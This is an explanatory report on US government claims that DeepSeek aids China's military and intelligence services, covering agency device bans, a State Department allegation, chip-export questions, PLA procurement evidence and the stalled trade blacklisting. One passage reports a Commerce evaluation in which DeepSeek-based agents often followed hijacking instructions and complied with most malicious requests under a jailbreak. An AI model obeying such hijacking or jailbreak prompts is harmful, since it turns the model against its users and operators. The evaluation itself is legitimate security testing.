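# US Executive-Branch Claims That DeepSeek Supports China's Military and Intelligence Services

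## DeepSeek and the first federal bans, January to March 2025

DeepSeek is a privately owned artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Its chatbot and language models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and within days US government agencies began to bar them from official computers. Between then and December 2026, officials across the executive branch made claims about the company that differ considerably in substance and in the evidence needed to prove them. The mildest is that people who use DeepSeek expose their data to China, and the bans of early 2025 mainly concerned this risk. Another is that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses DeepSeek's models. The most serious, which a senior State Department official made to Reuters in June 2025, is that the company itself willingly helps China's military and intelligence services.

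### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, studied information engineering at Zhejiang University. In February 2016, he and two classmates founded a hedge fund, High-Flyer, where he applied machine learning to trading and built large computing facilities that were later used for AI research. DeepSeek grew out of that work in July 2023. High-Flyer, a private firm, owns and funds DeepSeek.

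On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. A month earlier DeepSeek had said that it built a large language model in two months for less than $6 million. According to CNBC's *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’* (2025), DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% on 27 January as investors wondered whether AI would need so much expensive hardware.

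From the first day, people could use R1 in two ways. One was DeepSeek's hosted service, which consists of its app, its website and a programming interface that lets other companies' software query the model. The service sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek's computers, which run the model and return an answer. DeepSeek's privacy policy, updated on 14 February 2025, states that the company stores the information it collects, including users' inputs, IP addresses and device identifiers, on servers in China (DeepSeek, 2025). The company may use inputs to train its models, and it may share data with law enforcement and "public authorities" where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. A year later, DeepSeek still collected, processed and stored its users' personal data in China (DeepSeek, 2026).

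R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it without the developer's help or knowledge. DeepSeek published the parameters under the permissive MIT licence, along with six smaller models it had made by distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another. The technology site BGR explained that someone who runs DeepSeek's models on their own computer never connects to the company's servers, so the company collects no data from them. An American firm can also install the model on its own servers and sell access to it, in which case customers' prompts go to that firm and not to DeepSeek.

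Running the model on servers outside China keeps user data from being sent there, but leaves open whether the model's answers are reliable. *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes how the chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and began an answer about Taiwan's sovereignty that then disappeared. The open weights also affect how to judge the military claims, because a PLA unit can download R1 just as an American laboratory can, and its use of the model would not by itself show that DeepSeek had helped.

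### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Concerns about the hosted service centre on what Chinese officials can do with data stored in China. American officials and analysts most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which took effect on 28 June of that year. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 authorises intelligence agencies to request this help.

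Article 16 of China's intelligence law, as translated in the Canadian intelligence service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, allows officials on a lawful task to question organisations and individuals and to "read or collect relevant files, materials or items". Article 17 allows them to requisition communications equipment and premises, but they must pay for the use. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 5 includes military intelligence among the agencies that hold these powers, alongside the state security and public security services, so a PLA intelligence officer could legally ask DeepSeek for its users' data.

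Commentators disagree about how much the law added to existing practice. The Canadian publication treats it largely as a codification of what the security services already did, but Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations that marked a turn from defence to offence. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that Article 7 was meant to make companies gather or hand over information. Daum pointed out that the law punishes obstruction rather than failure to help, and that the words "in accordance with law" bring in other statutes, possibly including the personal data law. But Daum also thought that a Chinese company would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist, whatever the articles say.

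The US government had reached its own interpretation of China's security laws well before R1's release. In a 2023 bulletin, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that a group of these laws gave Beijing "expanded legal grounds for accessing and controlling data" that American firms hold in China. If the laws give Beijing those grounds for American firms' data, they also do so for data that a Chinese company keeps on servers in China.

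This legal power applies to every company in China, and its existence is not evidence that anyone has used it on DeepSeek. At the end of January 2025, Michigan Public found no public reports of Chinese officials using DeepSeek to obtain Americans' personal information. The lack of reports is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because Article 7's duty of secrecy would make it hard for a company to disclose a request. Samm Sacks, a Yale scholar of Chinese cybersecurity, told NPR that the risk was real because bulk data could reveal patterns of behaviour and help someone write more convincing phishing messages. Sacks added that Beijing already had plenty of other ways to get Americans' data, including hacking US telecoms companies and buying from commercial data brokers.

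### The bans, agency by agency

The Navy appeared to act first. On 24 January, four days after R1 came out, an email addressed to "shipmates" told recipients not to download, install or use DeepSeek's model "in any capacity", for work or privately. It cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". CNBC, which broke the story on 28 January, traced the warning to an advisory from a cyber workforce manager at the Naval Air Warfare Center. CNBC took the email for an all-hands order because it had gone to a distribution list named OpNav, for "Operational Navy".

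The Navy quickly played this down. According to TechSpot (2025), a Navy official told Business Insider that the email went to fewer than 40 people before circulating more widely, and that DeepSeek fell under 2023 guidance that also rules out ChatGPT. Commander Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the message was a reminder of a standing prohibition on publicly accessible, open-source AI systems, with DeepSeek as "the most recent example". The September 2023 memo behind that guidance warned that AI models save every prompt and that staff could leak sensitive or classified information in prompts. Nothing in the Navy's account indicates that the memo mentioned China.

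The official account is probably right that an email to a few dozen people did not set policy for the whole Navy. It matches the email's wording less well. Hawkins described a rule about official work, while the email also covered personal use, and a general worry about saved prompts does not explain an objection to the model's "origin". Somebody in the Navy was specifically concerned about a Chinese product, even if the Navy as an institution had issued no specific ban.

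The Pentagon's first measure was a network block. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, began blocking DeepSeek's website late on Tuesday 28 January. Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) cites a defence official who said that staff had by then been connecting their work computers to Chinese servers for at least two days. A second person familiar with the matter said that the agency acted after defence officials raised concerns about this use. Both spoke anonymously, and the agency did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The public therefore has no formal order from the agency, only a "Website Blocked" notice that cited operational reasons. The notice appeared on some screens the next day, while other machines could still open the site.

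The Pentagon's block on DeepSeek's website was imperfect, and it did not remove DeepSeek code already on military computers. Bloomberg reported that military personnel had begun downloading an earlier release of the code to their workstations in the autumn of 2024, and that security teams had allowed it because they had not noticed the connection to China. After R1's release, some of the military services began finding and deleting code from Chinese chatbots on individual machines. Meanwhile, thousands of Defense Department staff continued to use DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised American-run software platform that, according to its founder Nicolas Chaillan, does not connect them directly to Chinese servers.

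The services did not share a policy either. The Air Force had no guidance specific to DeepSeek, though it already barred staff from putting sensitive information into commercial AI tools without approval. In a June 2024 memo, the Army raised privacy and security problems with generative AI but discouraged commanders from banning it outright.

On 10 February, Senators Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt, Tommy Tuberville and Mark Kelly sent ten questions to Leslie Beavers, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, in a letter posted on Budd's website (U.S. Senate, 2025). They requested answers by 4 March. Among other things, they asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether those servers could have extracted sensitive information, whether the department had removed the app from all its devices, and what it had done about the staff involved. They did not ask whether DeepSeek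 worked with the PLA. The senators cited the intelligence community's view of China as the most active cyber threat to US networks and a 2023 inspector general's report on the department's use of mobile apps.

NASA's ban is the clearest of the early ones, because a named office issued it to the whole agency and gave a reason. In a memo on 31 January, NASA's chief artificial intelligence officer told all personnel that DeepSeek ran its servers outside the United States, and that this raised national security and privacy concerns. Taken literally, that reason would apply to any chatbot with servers abroad. The memo, quoted in CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025), prohibited staff from sharing agency data with DeepSeek's products or accessing them from NASA devices and networks. NASA's security operations centre blocked access at the same time.

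The Commerce Department's ban became public in March, when Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China’s DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, reported for Reuters that the department's bureaus had told staff about it in the preceding weeks. The report cited two people familiar with the matter and a message seen by Reuters. One mass email "broadly prohibited" access to "the new Chinese based AI DeepSeek" on all government equipment and told staff not to download, view or open any related application or website. The ban was meant to help keep the department's information systems safe. The report does not identify the bureaus or the author of the email, and the department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

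Several other departments acted with less publicity. In June 2025 they described their measures to the reporters of FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*:

- The Agriculture Department had blocked DeepSeek since 28 January through Microsoft security software, along with other public AI sites, on the basis of risk ratings that Microsoft supplies. It had recorded one attempt to get through since January.
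- The Transportation Department formally blocked it on 30 January, after some trouble catching all of its web addresses.
- The Energy Department blocked it as soon as it came out in January, according to a former official. In March the department's chief information officer barred it from departmental equipment and from personal devices that connect to the network, with conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories.
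- The Treasury saw no need for a ban by name, a former official said, because its existing supply-chain controls would have kept DeepSeek out anyway.

As far as the reporting shows, no central order prompted these separate bans. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer had conducted a "very informal" review, in which White House staff asked several agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek, and that nothing significant came of it. A ban covering all civilian agencies did not come until 2026. Outside the executive branch, the House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told congressional offices not to use the app, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

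### The grounds the agencies gave

Most of the bans were broader than the reason given for them. The concern about servers abroad applies to DeepSeek's hosted service, but NASA's memo covered all of the company's "products and services" on agency equipment, and Commerce told staff not to download anything related to DeepSeek. There may be good reasons to keep an unvetted foreign model off a government laptop even when it sends no data abroad, but the agencies did not explain them. The Energy Department came closest to distinguishing the model from the hosted service when it let its laboratories study the technology under conditions. The passages CNBC quoted from the Navy's email do not explain its "ethical concerns."

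In the passages that reporters quoted from these emails, memos and notices, no agency alleged that DeepSeek helps China's military, or even that the PLA uses its models. This omission is only weak evidence that the government had no such intelligence, because an information-technology office telling staff what they may install would be unlikely to disclose it. But the bans are not evidence for the allegation that the State Department official made in June 2025. They show that a number of agencies did not trust a Chinese service with their data, and several of those agencies already had rules that would have kept out almost any unapproved chatbot.

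## The State Department official's allegation of June 2025 and the evidence for it

On 23 June 2025, Reuters published an interview in which a senior State Department official said DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" for Chinese military and intelligence operations, an allegation missing from the device bans. The official added that this effort "goes above and beyond open-source access to DeepSeek's AI models". According to the Reuters text carried in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official spoke anonymously to discuss US government information. The official introduced the main allegation with "We understand that", which is how officials usually present an assessment.

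The remark about open-source access matters most, because it means the official was alleging more than the PLA's use of freely available models.

The official also claimed that DeepSeek passed user data to China's surveillance apparatus, that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records, that it had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and that it had access to large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips. Reuters asked whether sanctions or further export controls would follow, and the official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time".

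DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, its chips or the shell companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond either. Three days later, Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang replied at a news conference: "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." His remarks, as published in the state-run China Daily (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*), were brief and did not address any of the specific claims.

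### User data and restricted chips

The official said DeepSeek was already sharing "user information and statistics" with China's surveillance apparatus. This claim went further than the concern behind the early bans, which was that the Chinese state could demand user data. The published interview gives no document, date or recipient to support the claim.

Two months earlier, the House Select Committee on China had reported on the same subject in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025). The report cited researchers at Feroot Security, who had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that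 DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". The report has evidence of where the data goes and which laws apply there, but it cites no case of a Chinese agency receiving any of it.

The official's claim about H100s has better support. The United States has restricted exports of this advanced AI chip to China since 2022. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI startup had alleged on CNBC in January. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* reports that Nvidia designed the H800 for China and sold it there until the US restricted it too in 2023. Both accounts could be true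 if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and also held some H100s.

The House committee took its own figures from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee's press release said these chips "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". But half of them were H20s, which the committee's report urged the government to add to those controls.

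The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies to evade export controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded or give any details about the companies. The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely, through data centres in Southeast Asia. This would generally have been legal, because Chinese companies could use restricted chips in data centres abroad unless they were on a US trade blacklist or the chip exporter knew that they were using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. Nvidia said that it did not support parties that had broken export controls.

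Reuters mentioned two investigations, neither of which had established that DeepSeek did anything illegal. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Malaysia was looking into an unnamed Chinese company's use of servers with Nvidia chips. The House committee presented the link in the Singapore case as fact, referring to "the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek".

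On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official went further, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, and probably kept them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official also said that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips, according to Virginia Business. In December, the technology publication The Information had reported that data centres in other countries installed the chips and passed an inspection, and that the equipment was then dismantled and shipped to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information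 Says* (2025). Such smuggling would break US export rules, but it would not show that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

### The figure of 150 procurement references

The official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and of organisations affiliated with China's defence industry. This was the only number the official offered in support of the military allegation. Reuters could not independently verify the claim.

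An almost identical figure had been public for six days when the interview appeared. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), published on 17 June by the security company Recorded Future, counted "over 150 references to DeepSeek" in PLA and defence-industry procurement documents up to late May. The published interview gives no source for the official's number, which may have come from Haver or from a separate government search of the same records.

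The official's version leaves out Haver's caveat that some of the references are to the same document, so there are fewer than 150 documents. Recorded Future holds the documents and the report does not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. The earliest document dates from February 2025, shortly after R1's release, and most are from March to May. Haver concluded that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models quickly, but noted that the procurement documents do not show whether the PLA was using them for intelligence work.

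The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. This allegation is more serious than the count because, if it is true, the company itself has helped the military. But the published interview does not identify an institution, a service or a date, so nobody outside the government can check it.

### What is known about the PLA's use of DeepSeek

There is good public evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models and has begun to use them. For an October 2025 investigation, published by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. For *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation,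 a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) searched the PLA's procurement platform and found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They acknowledged that military AI notices are a small part of the platform, which posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

The Reuters review also describes particular projects:

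- In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour.
- Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions when they target small, slow, low-flying aircraft.
- Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that they said would take human planners 48 hours.

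Reuters could not verify the Xi'an claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed. An institution can apply for a patent on something it has never built. Reuters also found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100 chips. Those applications concern the universities' hardware and are not evidence about where DeepSeek gets its own.

In the best-documented cases, another company supplies the PLA. TRS, a Chinese data company, said in its 2024 annual report that in April 2024 it had adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation of its own large model. The report indicates that customers for an intelligence version of this model include "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defense University and its National University of Defense Technology. Haver relied on these claims in judging that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek's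 models for intelligence, but warned that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools that incorporate DeepSeek. They wrote most about Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells AI hardware built mainly around Huawei processors and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. The company won one of the largest of the PLA contracts.

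The military authors whom Cheung and Lau cite also appear to be working with the models that DeepSeek released publicly. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred the more compact V3 for these, but warned that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried that open software could expose code or let an enemy manipulate it. If DeepSeek had built a military version, one might expect these writers to discuss it, unless they had to keep it secret.

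Later research has not clarified much. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals, but its sample ends in December 2024, before R1 came out. Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser, concluded in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that the PLA was experimenting with Chinese models for planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. Remler cautioned that unclassified sources alone cannot show how ready those models are for military use.

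### From use to assistance

Because the models are open-weight, the PLA's use of them does not in itself show that DeepSeek helped. A contractor such as TRS can adapt a model and sell the result to a military unit without DeepSeek's knowledge. Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were offering DeepSeek's models to their customers when the interview appeared.

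Chinese researchers had already adapted an American model for military use. In June 2024 six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They built it by training Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, quotes Meta's director of public policy as calling any PLA use of its models "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms prohibit military use, but the company has little means of enforcing them once a model is public. Nobody concluded from the paper that Meta was willingly helping the PLA.

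A model's appearance in military documents does not prove that its developer assisted the military. Such documents can mention even a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. Haver found a 2024 tender from a state shipbuilding institute for a tool that would work through an "OpenAI interface", and a patent application from a PLA institute that discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The comparison with Meta is limited because Meta is an American company that publicly objected to the PLA's use of its model. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, published R1 under a licence that does not restrict military use, and did not respond when Reuters asked about military applications of its models. These differences make it more plausible that DeepSeek would cooperate if the PLA asked, but they do not show that the PLA asked or that DeepSeek did more than publish its models.

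Some in Washington think the distinction matters little in China. Remler argues that under the policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party's requests. But that argument applies to every Chinese AI company. It also fits poorly with the official's word "willingly", because if DeepSeek could not refuse, its compliance would be little evidence of what it wanted to do.

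Direct evidence of assistance could include a contract naming DeepSeek or an affiliate as the supplier, a custom model that DeepSeek made for a military customer and never released, or records of its engineers installing and maintaining a system for a PLA unit. Payments or reserved computing power would also count. Haver, Reuters, Cheung and Lau, and Remler describe no evidence of this kind. The official's remark about technology services implies that the government has some, but the department did not release it with the interview.

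The House committee's April 2025 report did not supply evidence for the official's allegation either. It said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored answers, probably copied American models through distillation, and apparently used restricted chips, but it did not allege that the company helps the PLA. Its closest claims were that Liang Wenfeng had studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems, and that DeepSeek had ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry considers strategically important. Neither connection shows that DeepSeek did military work. The committee was plainly hostile to DeepSeek and had met American AI companies during its investigation, so it would probably have made the allegation if it had found good unclassified evidence.

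In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the following January, the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, described DeepSeek as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His evidence was Cheung and Lau's article and a March 2025 brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, about non-combat uses such as military hospitals and defence mobilisation planning. These sources are evidence that the PLA uses the models, but the letter does not cite a contract between DeepSeek and the military.

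The new information in the letter came from internal Nvidia records that the committee had obtained. They show that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently in 2024 through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to an internal report, V3's full training needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a supported product for business customers. Moolenaar accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner, and that at the time "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". The Standard reported that Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. A Chinese embassy spokesperson objected to the politicisation of trade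 and technology.

Nvidia's own records are a good example of evidence of assistance because they describe technical work that its staff did for a particular customer. Nobody has published comparable records of DeepSeek working for the PLA.

The allegation could be true despite this gap. The PLA would not advertise its most sensitive contracts on a public platform, and some military work is classified, as Shanxi 100 Trust's eligibility for such projects indicates. The US government could also have intelligence that it cannot release without revealing how it got it. But a reader with only the public record cannot tell whether the official relied on a well-founded secret assessment or an overconfident reading of procurement data, and the official's use of the 150 figure makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

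The State Department has since made the allegation in its own name. When Reuters asked about the findings of its October 2025 investigation, a department spokesperson repeated the June statement about willing support almost word for word. The Pentagon declined to comment on the PLA's use of AI, and the Treasury and Commerce departments did not answer Reuters' questions. The spokesperson's remarks, as published by NDTV, include no contract, PLA unit or example of work that DeepSeek had done.

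## The White House, the Commerce Department and the trade blacklist, January 2025 to June 2026

If other departments believed the State Department's allegation, they had a strong reason to restrict American exports to DeepSeek. The usual tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but Commerce never published the entry. Reuters' sources attributed the delay to fear of a quarrel with Beijing and did not mention doubts about the evidence.

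### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Under the export regulations, any member department can propose a name. Adding it takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president. The committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

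Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then publishes the name in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and does not have to give advance notice or invite comments. The committee's vote does not bind American suppliers until publication. From then on, they need a licence to deal with the company, and BIS will probably refuse one, as Liang (2026) explains in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

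BIS also gives a reason in the published entry, though sometimes it cites only a risk. In March 2025, it listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese cloud computing company, and accused them of contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. When BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, in November 2026, it cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had taken place. A DeepSeek entry could therefore accuse the company of military work or of evading chip controls, or say only that it poses a risk.

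Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would have a limited effect because the company gives its models away. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company but not what they get from it, so they could still download R1 or use DeepSeek's app, and American cloud providers could still host the models. DeepSeek could also keep using open-source software, because the export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download.

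A listing would matter more for hardware and technical help. Nvidia's most advanced chips already need a licence for China, but a listing that covered all US-controlled items would extend that requirement to ordinary equipment and commercial software. It could also apply to the kind of unpublished engineering advice that Nvidia gave DeepSeek in 2024. Unlisted Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a listing would make this harder for DeepSeek.

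### What the White House and Commerce said in early 2025

In his first public reaction, President Trump treated DeepSeek as a commercial rival. On 27 January 2025 he told House Republicans in Florida that its release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", and said a cheaper way of building AI was a good thing. The next day his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated the phrase and said the National Security Council was looking into the security implications. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models.

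When a reporter later asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he reportedly said that it was not and that the United States would benefit from cheaper AI. That is hard to reconcile with the State Department official's statement in June. But it was a brief answer to a broad question, and Trump may have been thinking about the technology rather than the company's customers. It does not show that he had been briefed on military links and dismissed them.

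Howard Lutnick was harsher at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January, before he became commerce secretary. He said he did not believe that DeepSeek had been "done all above board", accused the company of taking American intellectual property and getting around the controls on Nvidia's chips, and promised to be very strong on the subject. Within days, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used American chips that US rules barred from China. Like Lutnick's testimony, the inquiry concerned where DeepSeek got its technology, not any work it did for the PLA. Commerce has not announced a finding.

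In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering banning DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices and American app stores, and limiting how US cloud companies could offer its models. Commerce had already banned the chatbot from its own devices. In April, the New York Times reported that the administration was weighing penalties that would stop DeepSeek from buying American technology, and was debating whether to bar Americans from using its services.

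Removing the app from stores would protect users' data but do little to the PLA, which does not depend on the app. Cutting off American technology could slow DeepSeek's development of future models, including any it might build for the military, though it would not protect users' privacy. The Department of Homeland Security eventually issued a ban across civilian agencies in 2026. The proposal to cut off American technology fell under the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

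DeepSeek was not in the first large round of additions, in March 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* noted. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, that round contained about 80 organisations, more than 50 of them based in China, which the US accused of seeking advanced knowledge in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes.

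### Commerce tests the models

Commerce's most detailed public work on DeepSeek came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

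The American models generally performed better. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, finding that one of OpenAI's smaller models performed similarly for 35% less on average.

In CAISI's security tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as handling email. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also compiled a set of misleading Chinese Communist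 Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of them as the American models did.

Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results give agencies good reason to be careful about building software on DeepSeek's models, even if they run the models on their own servers. But tests of a model's behavior cannot show whether its developer has a contract with a PLA unit, and a model that is easy to hijack would be a liability for the PLA too.

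### Approval without publication

By the time CAISI published its results, the government had been considering Chinese companies for the Entity List for months during trade negotiations, and the talks had not stopped BIS from adding some. In September 2025 the bureau listed 32 organisations, including 23 Chinese companies, while high-level talks with Beijing continued, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. In late October, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a broad trade truce. Under the truce, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

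Reuters reported in June 2026 that BIS had published no additions to the list since October. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade. Two people familiar with the matter said the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and other companies in 2025, and that listings for more than 100 companies deemed security risks were awaiting publication. One source said at least 75 of the Chinese organisations slated for the list worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

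The delay also affected other companies in the queue. One source said the committee had planned to blacklist several Chinese companies for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Another said officials had identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and had picked out makers of drones and robot dogs for China's military as potential targets.

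The sources said Commerce had decided to wait. One of them and other people familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. The bureau did not directly answer questions about the gap and did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. It said in a statement that it used "many policy and enforcement tools, including the Entity List", every day to combat bad actors. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek or CXMT outside normal business hours.

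The account of the vote rests on anonymous sources, but later public remarks make the explanation for the delay more credible. In November 2026, when lawmakers were asking why Commerce had not yet listed Megaspeed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that many other departments had pushed for the listing and that "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Lutnick as being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Both were discussing a different company, but they described the same situation as Reuters' sources had in June, in which other departments wanted a listing and Commerce held it back for diplomatic reasons.

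*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that an approval normally leads to a listing. The vote is therefore the strongest sign so far that concern about DeepSeek extended beyond the State Department. If the sources are right, enough departments agreed that the company met the legal standard for a listing.

Reuters did not report the grounds for the committee's vote, who proposed DeepSeek, or how each department voted. It repeated the State Department's claims about military support and shell companies as background, but did not say that the committee relied on them. The evidence about chips is better than the public evidence about military support, and could have been enough to justify the vote. Commerce did not publish the entry, so it never had to put its reason in writing.

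### The argument over holding back

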